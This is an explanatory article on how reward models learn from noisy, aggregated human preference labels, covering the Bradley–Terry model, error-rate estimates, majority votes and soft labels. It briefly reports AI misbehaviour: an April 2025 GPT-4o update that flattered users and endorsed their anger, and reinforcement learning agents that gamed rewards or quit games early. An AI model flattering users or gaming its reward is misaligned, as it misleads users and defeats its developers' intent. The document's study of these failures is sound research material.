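# Training reward models on noisy and aggregated human preference labels

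## Reward models and the kinds of label they learn from

A reward model is a neural network that gives an AI system's output a single score. It learns from human judgements, recorded as labels, to give higher scores to outputs people prefer. Developers use reward models mainly to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in qualities that a program can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. To produce a label, a person most often reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two responses and their label make up a preference pair.

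People sometimes mark the wrong response by accident, and they disagree with one another. Many labels also reach the developer only as summaries, such as a majority vote, a count of upvotes or an average rating, without the individual judgements. Anyone who trains a reward model therefore has to reduce the influence of wrong labels without losing too much usable data.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

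Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but in other settings a designer has to write a reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which the function did not capture the designer's intent. Some agents piled up intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written function with people's judgements.

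It would take people too many hours to judge every action, so a reward model learns to predict their judgements and then supplies the rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) established the modern form of this method. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip was better. They spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which was enough for the agent to learn most of the tasks.

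In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general instruction-following to produce InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score from the reward model on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

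The reward model's errors reach the language model in that last step. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the reward model a proxy objective because it stands in for what people want, which the training process can't access directly. If the reward model scores flattery a little too high, the language model learns to produce more of it. Developers limit this effect with a penalty that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those it had before this stage, but the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

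In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it within days. In its early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes in the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because several things changed at once, the case can't isolate the effect of the clicks, but it suggests that bias in the labels can quickly affect a model's behaviour.

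Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the preferred response higher. Lambert warns in *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his textbook that this number is "a proxy for a proxy", since the reward model is itself only a proxy for what people want. A method that adds two points of accuracy might not produce a better chatbot.

### From a choice to a score

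A label records only which response won, so turning labels into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the score gap, the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the differences between scores matter, adding 5 to every score changes no prediction.

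Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Taking logarithms turns a product over thousands of pairs into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into something to minimise, so each pair contributes the loss

−log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one)

| Score gap | Judgements that favour the higher-scoring response | Loss when the label names that response | Loss when the label names the other |
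|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The last column shows why wrong labels do so much harm. The slope of the loss determines how much a single label changes the scores. At a gap of 2, the slope is 0.12 for a label that favors the better response, which widens the gap, and 0.88 for one that favors the worse response, which narrows it. One wrong label therefore cancels about seven right ones, so the gap stays at 2 when about 88% of the labels are right, as the table shows.

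The Bradley–Terry model therefore already allows for some disagreement. The label error rate, *e*, is the probability that a label names the wrong response in a pair, assuming that a right answer exists. If the right answer is the response with the higher true score, the model implies an *e* of 12% when the true scores differ by 2, 27% when they differ by 1, and 45% when they differ by 0.2.

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". A single score per response cannot represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, which people sometimes have on complex questions. People's preferences also change over time and with the wording of the question.

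### Three shapes of aggregated label

A reward model's loss function needs only one judgement per pair. An aggregated label summarises several judgements, and the form of the summary determines which information is lost.

Several voters may judge the same pair. The 2026 paper *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* uses three AI models from different families as voters. Each model reads the same evidence about two research proposals and picks one, and the majority choice becomes the label. We write *n* for the number of pairs in a dataset and *m* for the number of votes on each pair, so *m* is 3 here. A majority label doesn't record the margin, since 2–1 and 3–0 votes produce the same label. The vote share, which is the fraction of voters who preferred a given example, does record the margin and can serve as a soft label, a training target between 0 and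 1. Christiano and colleagues had already used soft labels for ties, giving each clip a target of one half.

Ordinary preference data usually collects judgements from many people without combining them into a shared label for each comparison. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, write that reward models learn from "aggregate pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers", which can suggest more aggregation than the data contains. InstructGPT drew on about 40 contractors, but most of its comparisons had only one label (*m* = 1). The pairs counted in its *n* are not independent either. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all from one person in one sitting, and one misplaced response can make up to eight of them wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found these pairs so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted in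 a single pass over the shuffled data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

Other data contain only a total or a mean for each item, such as a comment's upvotes, a product's star ratings or a paper's citations, so the pairs have to be constructed. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 2.1 million scientific papers, matched papers from the same field and period, and labelled the one with significantly more citations as preferred, which produced 720,341 pairs. A model trained on these pairs then served as the reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas. It compared the candidate ideas with each other, and each idea's reward was the share of the other candidates it was preferred to. The preferences between papers were inferred from citation totals, without any scientist comparing the two papers directly.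 Totals also depend on how many people saw each item, so matching by field and date matters. Ratings can be converted more crudely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) splits them at the mean into good and bad, so two items just either side of the mean get opposite labels, while two items far apart on the same side get the same label.

The third kind is the group label, which applies to a whole set of examples without recording which of them led to it. When OpenAI tests a candidate model, it gives the model to a small group of users and looks at aggregate measures such as the rate of thumbs-up clicks. The result is a single label for everything the model wrote during the trial. The sycophantic GPT-4o update passed this test because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later concluded that the measures were not detailed enough to show what was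 wrong.

A single label for a whole output doesn't show which parts were good or bad. Some reward models for mathematics take one label, correct or incorrect, for a full solution and copy it onto every token (a word or piece of a word), so a sound first step in a failed solution counts as incorrect. Working out which parts deserve credit is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the labelled unit grows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) nonetheless collects preferences over an agent's full runs rather than short segments. Christiano and colleagues had used short clips and trained their network so that the sum of its predicted rewards over a clip's steps fitted the label. The network therefore has to learn how to divide the credit among steps from comparisons of many clips.

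A group label applies to a group of examples. Work on groups of people addresses a different problem. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for instance, clusters users with similar preferences and trains a separate scoring component for each cluster. Each label still comes from one user and applies to one segment of behaviour, so its credit doesn't have to be divided among several examples.

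### Three things called noise

Papers on preference data use the word "noise" for at least three kinds of error, and they respond very differently to averaging.

The simplest label errors are random slips, such as misreading a question or clicking the wrong button. Slips are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones, so the Bradley–Terry model does not account for them: its predicted error rate approaches zero as the reward gap between the two responses grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted agreement at 95% however large the gap. Experimenters usually simulate slips by choosing a fixed share of pairs uniformly at random and swapping their labels, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does.

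Averaging removes random errors well. If each voter errs independently 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. Even with one vote per pair, training averages across pairs, because one network fits them all and random errors don't consistently favor any kind of response. If 10% of labels flip at random, a true reward gap of 2 between two responses shrinks to a fitted gap of about 1.4, but the better response still scores higher. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that one 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original labels had 84.3% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Accuracy fell to 75.7% when the experimenters made half the labels arbitrary, and to 53.2%, close to guessing, when they made all of them arbitrary.

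A second kind of error is more likely when the two responses are close in quality. Researchers call it instance-dependent noise because its rate varies from pair to pair. Majority voting reduces this error much less. When each voter errs 45% of the time, the majority of three still errs 43% of the time. A wrong label on two nearly equal responses distorts the reward model only slightly, though. Correcting for this noise is the larger problem because, according to *CleanRM* (2026), existing denoising methods assume that the error rate is the same for every pair.

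Systematic bias is an error that many raters share, such as a liking for answers that agree with them. Suppose that on some type of pair 60% of raters fall for the more flattering response. A majority of three then picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of thirty-one does so far more often. More pairs don't help either, because every new pair of that type leans the same way. Averaging removes only the part of an error that differs from one judgement to the next, so correcting a shared bias takes information from outside the pool: other raters, a trusted set of labels, or a known cause that the training can adjust for. (Where raters differ because they want different things, there may be no right answer for *e* to refer to.)

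### What removing noise costs

Most ways of removing noise require extra labels or discard examples. A team that can pay for 30,000 judgements can collect one each on 30,000 pairs or three each on 10,000. Ouyang and colleagues mostly bought single labels "for cost reasons", and acknowledged that they could have used repeated labels to find where their contractors disagreed.

Christiano and colleagues dropped every pair that a contractor could not compare, and Tong and colleagues kept only pairs with a significant difference in citations. These rules remove doubtful labels, but they also remove the close calls that a reward model needs in order to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Discarding data can also be expensive, even before any filtering by algorithm. Lambert's eighth lecture describes a typical contract for human preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer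 throws out much of the first batches while the instructions are being worked out.

Changing the training loss keeps every pair in the dataset, but a loss that corrects for label errors needs an estimate of how often they occur. *CleanRM* gets this estimate from a small set of clean labels, and acknowledges that these may be costly to obtain in some domains.

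## Measuring how noisy the labels are

Anyone deciding whether to pay for extra votes also needs an estimate of *e*, which can't be calculated from the labels alone. Researchers have to compare the labels with something else, such as a second annotator's labels, the judgments of a set of other models, the same annotator's labels from another day, or known answers. Each comparison measures a different part of the error, and the estimates for one widely used dataset range from 7% to 39%.

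### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two annotators label the same pair, each makes a mistake with probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², and when both are wrong, which has probability e², because a pair has only one wrong answer. So

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

and, solving for *e*,

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

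Two annotators who toss coins still agree half the time, so 50% agreement corresponds to labels with no information in them.

Some of the best-known agreement figures come from the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in which people compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives the figures in the table below. The last column shows the result of applying the formula.

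| Who judged, and what | Agreement | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, whole dataset | 72% | 17% |
| Researchers, two summaries from the same trained model | about 65% | 23% |
| Researchers, a model's summary against a human-written one | about 80% | 11% |
| Researchers, after discussion | about 95% | – |

The formula doesn't apply to the last row, because people who have discussed a comparison no longer err independently. The jump to 95% could mean that discussion exposed real oversights, or that some researchers deferred to their colleagues.

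The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard, which the researchers' figures contradict. An agreement rate of 72% would also arise if half the pairs were coin tosses and annotators erred only 3% of the time on the rest. They would agree on 50% of the first half and 94% of the second, which averages 72%. If all pairs were equally hard, every label would be a little doubtful and a few extra votes would settle most pairs, whereas in the mixed dataset extra votes would be wasted on the coin tosses and the other labels would already be nearly perfect.

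Real data contains both pairs that divide annotators and pairs they agree on. Gooding and Mansoor show two pairs of summaries that 22 annotators judged. The vote split 11–11 on summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States, while all 22 preferred the same summary of a post by someone dating a married man. Two annotators picked at random would agree 48% of the time on the first pair and always on the second. The average, 74%, is close to the agreement rate for the whole dataset but far from the rate for either pair.

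Variation between pairs also makes the formula underestimate the error rate. In the half-coin-toss dataset, the average error rate is 26.5% if we assume the coin-toss pairs have a right answer, but the formula still gives 17%. In general, agreement is higher than it would be if every pair had the average *e*, and the difference is twice the variance of *e* across pairs. Shared mistakes have the same effect, because two people misled by the same flattering phrase will agree with each other. An error rate derived from agreement is therefore best treated as a minimum.

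A third vote helps to tell the two cases apart. Gooding and Mansoor report that taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%. If agreement was measured against one further judgement of the same quality, it should rise to 78% with a uniform error rate of 17%, and to 73% with the half-coin-toss dataset. On that assumption, the summarisation data is much closer to the uniform case, which fits the moderate spread between the researchers' hard and easy comparisons.

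### Auditing labels without a second annotator

Anthropic's HH dataset has about 161,000 training pairs of chatbot replies, which crowd workers compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. Each pair has only one label, so there is no agreement rate from which to estimate label noise. Auditors have used models in place of a second annotator.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) assembled a committee of eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench and counted how many of them agreed with each label. No model agreed with 7.1% of the labels, one to three models agreed with 18.7%, four to seven with 37.2%, and all eight with 37.1%. The paper describes the first two groups, over 25% of the dataset, as having low or no agreement with the committee.

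The 25% figure is not the error rate, because it includes labels on which the models were divided. A label is probably wrong when all eight models contradict it, but when three agree with it and five do not, the two replies may simply be close in quality. If each model chose at random, three or fewer would agree with the label 36% of the time. The models are also not independent. Reward models of this kind often train on the same public datasets, such as UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, so they can share a bias that the annotators did not have.

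Yeh and colleagues compared the committee's votes with human judgments. They drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups and had three new annotators judge every pair, with the option of answering "both are good" or "both are bad" instead of picking one reply. The more models agreed with the original label, the more often the new annotators did too. The annotators sometimes rejected labels that the whole committee had contradicted, and the researchers attributed 64% of those cases to plain mislabelling. In one example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred a reply that suggests asking the dog over one that suggests a dog bed and toys.

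For other pairs, the original label was often neither right nor wrong. Low or no agreement with the committee was almost twice as common for harmlessness pairs (39%) as for helpfulness pairs (21%), and the new annotators often found both replies in a harmlessness pair bad. When the new annotators disagreed with each other, it was mostly because the questions were subjective or they applied different standards. Mislabelling caused only 2% of these disagreements.

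*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives a much higher estimate for HH, 39%. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels that contradict a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items. There are almost exactly twice as many items as pairs, so the audit probably treated each reply as a separate item labeled "preferred" or "rejected". This would inflate the count, because a classifier that rates each reply on its own would tend to predict "rejected" for the better of two bad replies, and Cleanlab would then flag its correct "preferred" label.

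The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged between 1% and 6% of items in three datasets where each response has its own score, and 48% in SHP, which consists of comparisons between Reddit comments.

The rate at which AI judges agree with the labels is a second reason to doubt the 39%. If that share of the pair labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of them. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiles disagreement rates from earlier work, which show AI judges agreeing with roughly 70% of HH labels. Random errors can therefore affect at most about 30% of the pairs, unless the AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as the crowd workers. The gap is larger for SHP, where reward models agree with 74% of the labels, although a perfect judge would agree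 with only 52% if 48% were wrong at random.

A reasonable estimate is that 7% of the HH labels are flagrant errors. A better-informed judge would probably reverse a larger share, perhaps 20% to 30%, but careful people also disagree on many of those pairs.

### Repeated questions and test questions

Having one person rate the same item twice isolates the errors that vary between occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-identical items that the same person had rated more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of cases. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions when a chatbot answered "Hello" with a standard greeting.

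In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%. This overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven prompt pairs it is based on, one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so their scores should have differed somewhat. In the other three pairs, where both prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

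These percentages don't convert to *e*, because a rating can drift by 20 points without changing which of two responses the person prefers. Repeating a question also can't detect mistakes that an annotator makes every time, such as those from always picking the longer answer. Averaging doesn't cancel out the inconsistency either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts 13 points less harmful than the other half did, so their ratings lower the average.

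Test questions with known answers help detect a different problem, carelessness. Few questions in preference data have an indisputable answer, so Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*) used the pairs on which an existing reward model was most certain as test questions. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with over 90% of the human labels for the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain. Among 90 annotators they recruited online, those who answered every test question correctly were also more accurate on the ordinary questions than those who missed at least one. The gap was wider than with the usual attention checks, which are easy to spot because they tell the annotator which option to select.

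The test pairs can be used to estimate how often an annotator guesses, but not the error rate on hard pairs, because they are easy by design. In the half-coin-toss dataset, they would come only from the easy half and would show an error rate of 3%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless label as a coin toss, which comes out right half the time. On that model, someone who gets 5% of the test pairs wrong is guessing on about 10% of all pairs, the rate that Christiano and colleagues had assumed for their contractors. The same paper argues against grading annotators by their agreement with an expert, because a careful annotator may have different preferences, and proposes checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels.

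### What the noise does to a trained model

Researchers can test how much label errors matter by adding them on purpose and measuring the resulting model. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with models that are small by today's standards. They trained a "gold" reward model on real human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters then wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the gold scores, deliberately getting between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong.

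Gao and colleagues trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. They then measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's response higher than one from before the training.

Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels contain no information, it lost more often than it won.

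This may be because, when errors are random, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 1 − 2*e* of the total. That margin is 60% of the labels when *e* is 20% and 20% when *e* is 40%. While the margin is wide, the labels in a large dataset still clearly favour the better responses overall. If the same curve holds for other data, the disagreement over HH's error rate matters in practice, because a true rate of 25% would lie on the gentle part of the curve and 39% at the edge of the steep part.

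Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips that are more common on close pairs, and flips caused by adding random errors to the gold scores. At equal noise rates, all three did similar harm. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a wrong label on two nearly equal responses does little damage. It may be partly because the win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. None of the three kinds consistently favours a type of response, such as flattery, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a bias that labellers share.

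More recent experiments have mostly measured the reward model. In the *Beyond Binary Preferences* test with half the labels arbitrary, about 25% of the labels were wrong, and the reward model's accuracy fell by about nine points. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, the choice of training method mattered more than the amount of noise at flip rates from 5% to 20%. With the paper's noise-tolerant training, raising the flip rate from 5% to 20% increased the squared error against unaltered test labels from 0.056 to 0.063 on HelpSteer and from 0.104 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. With ordinary training, the errors at 20% noise were 0.083 and 0.120.

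### When the test labels are wrong too

Those experiments kept their test labels clean. Developers who test a reward model on ordinary human labels have errors in the test set as well. Suppose that the reward model truly picks the better response with probability *a*, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

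| True accuracy | Measured, e = 10% | Measured, e = 17% | Measured, e = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| 80% | 74% | 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The top row shows the highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to score against noisy labels. On labels as noisy as the summarisation data appears to be, a perfect reward model would score 83%, and one that is right nine times in ten would score about 76%. Label noise also inflates some published "noise rates" for reward models. Gao and colleagues compiled a list in which reward models disagree with 21% to 27% of the reference preferences for the summarisation task. If those references are human labels with an *e* of 17%, the models' true error rate is about 7% to 15%.

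Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models, multiplying them by 1 − 2*e*. At 17% noise, a true improvement of two points shows up as 1.3 points. The test set that Gooding and Mansoor used had 1,267 pairs, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and a measured gain of 1.3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. A developer can correct for the noise by solving the formula for *a*, but the answer depends heavily on *e*. A measured 76% means a true accuracy of about 83% if *e* is 10%, and 93% if *e* is 20%.

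Given enough test pairs, random label errors don't change the ranking of models, but biases that annotators share can reverse it. If the annotators chose a flattering but worse reply on a fifth of the pairs and the better reply on the rest, a reward model that always picks the better reply scores 80%, while one that has learned the annotators' bias toward flattery scores 100%. A reward model that scores above the ceiling implied by a careful estimate of *e* may therefore have learned to predict the annotators' mistakes.

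### Test accuracy and the quality of the policy

Even with perfect test labels, a reward model's accuracy would be only a rough guide to the quality of the policy, the language model trained against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as flawed substitutes. For every pairing, they measured how much true reward a policy gained from the substitute, as a share of what it would have gained from the true reward model.

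The experiment raised the reward in two ways, best-of-n sampling and PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. The rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to policies of quite different quality. The labels in this experiment came from the "true" reward model. Human test labels contain errors, which would weaken the correlation further.

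This is partly because accuracy gives every test pair the same weight. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so mistakes about those responses matter more. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best on pairs that compared a top-ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-n, which optimises less aggressively, it predicted the outcome best on pairs that compared a middling response with a poor one.

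Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply in the simplest case, where the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of reward-model score then brings, on average, only a fraction *d* of a point of true reward. Their equations reduce to

d = sin²(π(a − ½))

with the angle in radians. An accuracy of 90% gives a *d* of 0.90, 80% gives 0.65, and 75% gives 0.50. The experiments did not always follow this curve. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels stood for the truth, optimising against the others hardly ever lowered the true reward. When the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped stood for the truth, continued optimisation lowered it for nearly all of them, including some whose accuracy was similar to that in the first case. All ten reward models got their errors from random flips, so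 the correlations may not carry over to reward models with different biases.

A large improvement in a reward model can also lead to a smaller improvement in the policy trained with it. The noise-tolerant training in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* cut the reward model's squared error on a safety dataset by 36% compared with ordinary training. Policies trained with the improved reward model scored 1% to 5% higher on most of the paper's safety tests and 24% higher on one.

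Developers can make the test more informative by collecting more responses to each prompt. When Wen and colleagues used five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's result rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. They then held the number of comparisons fixed and simulated annotators who make Bradley–Terry errors. Extra responses still helped predict best-of-n results, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

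## Combining several votes on the same pair

The most direct way to lower the error rate is to ask several annotators about the same pair and combine their answers. We assume here that every pair has one right answer, since combining votes from annotators with different aims requires other methods. The benefit depends on whether annotators make mistakes independently and on how much information about the votes the combined label keeps.

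### Majority vote

If three annotators each err independently with probability *e*, their majority is wrong when two of them err or when all three do:

majority error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

At an *e* of 20% this comes to 10.4%, about half the error rate of a single label. Five votes lower it to 5.8%.

| One vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
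| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Three votes remove nearly three quarters of the errors when *e* is 10%, but only about an eighth when *e* is 40%. The table skips even numbers because a fourth vote doesn't make the majority label more accurate. It can turn a 2–1 lead into a tie but can't reverse it, and if a developer settles ties by tossing a coin, the error rate is the same as with three votes (10.4% when *e* is 20%).

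The calculation fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that on one pair in ten everyone picks the more flattering response although it is worse, and that on the other pairs each annotator errs independently 11% of the time. A single label is still wrong 20% of the time. A majority of three is wrong 13% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 11% of the time, almost twice the calculated 5.8%. The votes on the pairs where everyone errs are also unanimous, so they look like the most reliable labels in the dataset.

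### Vote shares as soft labels

Unlike a majority label, the vote share keeps the margin of the vote, and training on it loses nothing that the Bradley–Terry loss could have used. To see why, suppose that *k* of *m* annotators prefer A, and write *z* for the score gap, A's score minus B's. Training on each vote separately gives the pair a total loss of

−k log σ(z) − (m − k) log σ(−z)

Dividing by *m* and writing *p* for the vote share k/m gives

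−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)

This is the cross-entropy loss with the vote share as a soft label. For each pair, the two losses differ only by the factor *m*, so the same scores minimise both. If all pairs have the same number of votes, the factor only rescales the total loss. If the numbers vary, multiplying each pair's loss by its own *m* makes the two totals equal. The vote share doesn't record who cast which vote, which is useful to know when some annotators are better than others.

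| Vote | Majority label | Vote share | Gap that minimises the loss on the vote share | Chance that the majority is right if every *e* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 80% |
| 4–1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 98.5% |
| 5–0 | 1 | 1.0 | no limit | 99.9% |

Suppose the reward model already puts a gap of 2 between the responses in the first row. Training on the majority label widens the gap, with a slope of 0.12. Training on the vote share narrows it, with a slope of 0.28, because a gap of 2 implies that 88% of annotators would choose A and only 60% did.

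The last column shows that a vote share differs from the probability that A is the better response. If all errors are random slips, a 3–2 vote makes A four times as likely as B to be the better response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same split means that the two responses are nearly equal in quality, so the fitted gap is small. Both interpretations favour A, so the choice between them mostly affects the size of the gap between the scores.

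Soft labels have a less certain effect on a policy trained directly on them. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares three versions of DPO. The first uses yes-or-no labels, the second uses cross-entropy on soft labels, and the third multiplies the score gap inside the loss by 2p − 1, so an evenly split pair has no effect on training. Google's PaLM 2-L model supplied the soft labels in place of human voters.

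On a set of everyday planning tasks, the policy trained on yes-or-no labels beat PaLM 2-L's own responses 83% of the time. The cross-entropy version did so 76% of the time, and the third version 85%. Of the same trained models, the cross-entropy version predicted preferences most accurately on average. The yes-or-no version was 94% accurate on familiar kinds of pairs, but 62% to 66% accurate on pairs that included responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The paper explains these results by arguing that cross-entropy fits the data faithfully, even where the data contains many poor responses, while text generation picks out the single most likely response.

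A reward model has to predict preferences, so the second result supports training it with cross-entropy on the vote share. The evidence is indirect, though, because PaLM 2-L provided both the training labels and the verdicts.

### Graded answers

An annotator can also report how much better a response is, but this detail often goes unused. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four degrees of preference, merged the top two and discarded the pairs rated at the other two.

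Liu and colleagues turn each answer into a number, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and train on it as if it were a vote share. The target is unbiased under one condition, which they call the wisdom of the crowd: on every pair, the annotators' numbers must average out to the share of the population that prefers the first response. If 80% of people prefer A, any of these patterns of answers would satisfy it:

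| Options | Answers that average 0.8 | Typical distance of one answer from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% "better", 20% "worse" | 0.40 |
| Three, with a tie | 60% "better", 40% "same" | 0.24 |
| Five | 20% "better", 80% "slightly better" | 0.10 |

The last column gives the standard deviation. Averaging *m* independent answers divides it by the square root of *m*, so in this example one answer on the five-option scale is as precise as the average of 16 yes-or-no votes.

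The condition is hard to meet because each annotator has to express a personal judgement on a scale that describes other people. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Without such an instruction, the condition easily fails, because the method treats how strongly one person prefers a response as if it were the share of people who prefer it. For example, if everyone slightly prefers A and says so, the target is 0.75 although the true share is 100%.

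In their experiments, the researchers used a large reward model to stand in for the population. They converted its scores into preference probabilities and drew two-, three- and five-option labels from them in a way that guaranteed the condition held. They then trained two small models on each kind of label, with five runs per setting. On RewardBench, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76.7% with two options, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. Training on the exact probabilities gave 81.9%, so five options provided most of the gain available from finer labels. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with either three or five options. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were under half a point. These results measure the value of graded labels when the condition holds, but because the labels were simulated, they can't show whether people meet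 it.

A second experiment held the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties. Replacing up to three quarters of the decisive labels with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by less than two points. When every label was a tie, both models scored at or below chance, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly. Ties therefore carry usable information as long as some pairs have decisive labels, and discarding them shrinks the dataset for no clear benefit.

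The choice of numbers is still arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* estimates the spacing of the options from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The method treats the score gap as a position on a line and places thresholds on the line to divide one answer from the next. The probability of an answer is the difference between two logistic functions:

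P(answer) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A gap of 2 then gives a 27% chance of "significantly better", 35% of "better", 20% of "slightly better", 11% of a tie and 8% of any answer that favours the other response. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to maximize the probability of the observed answers. It also needs a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number can keep lowering the loss.

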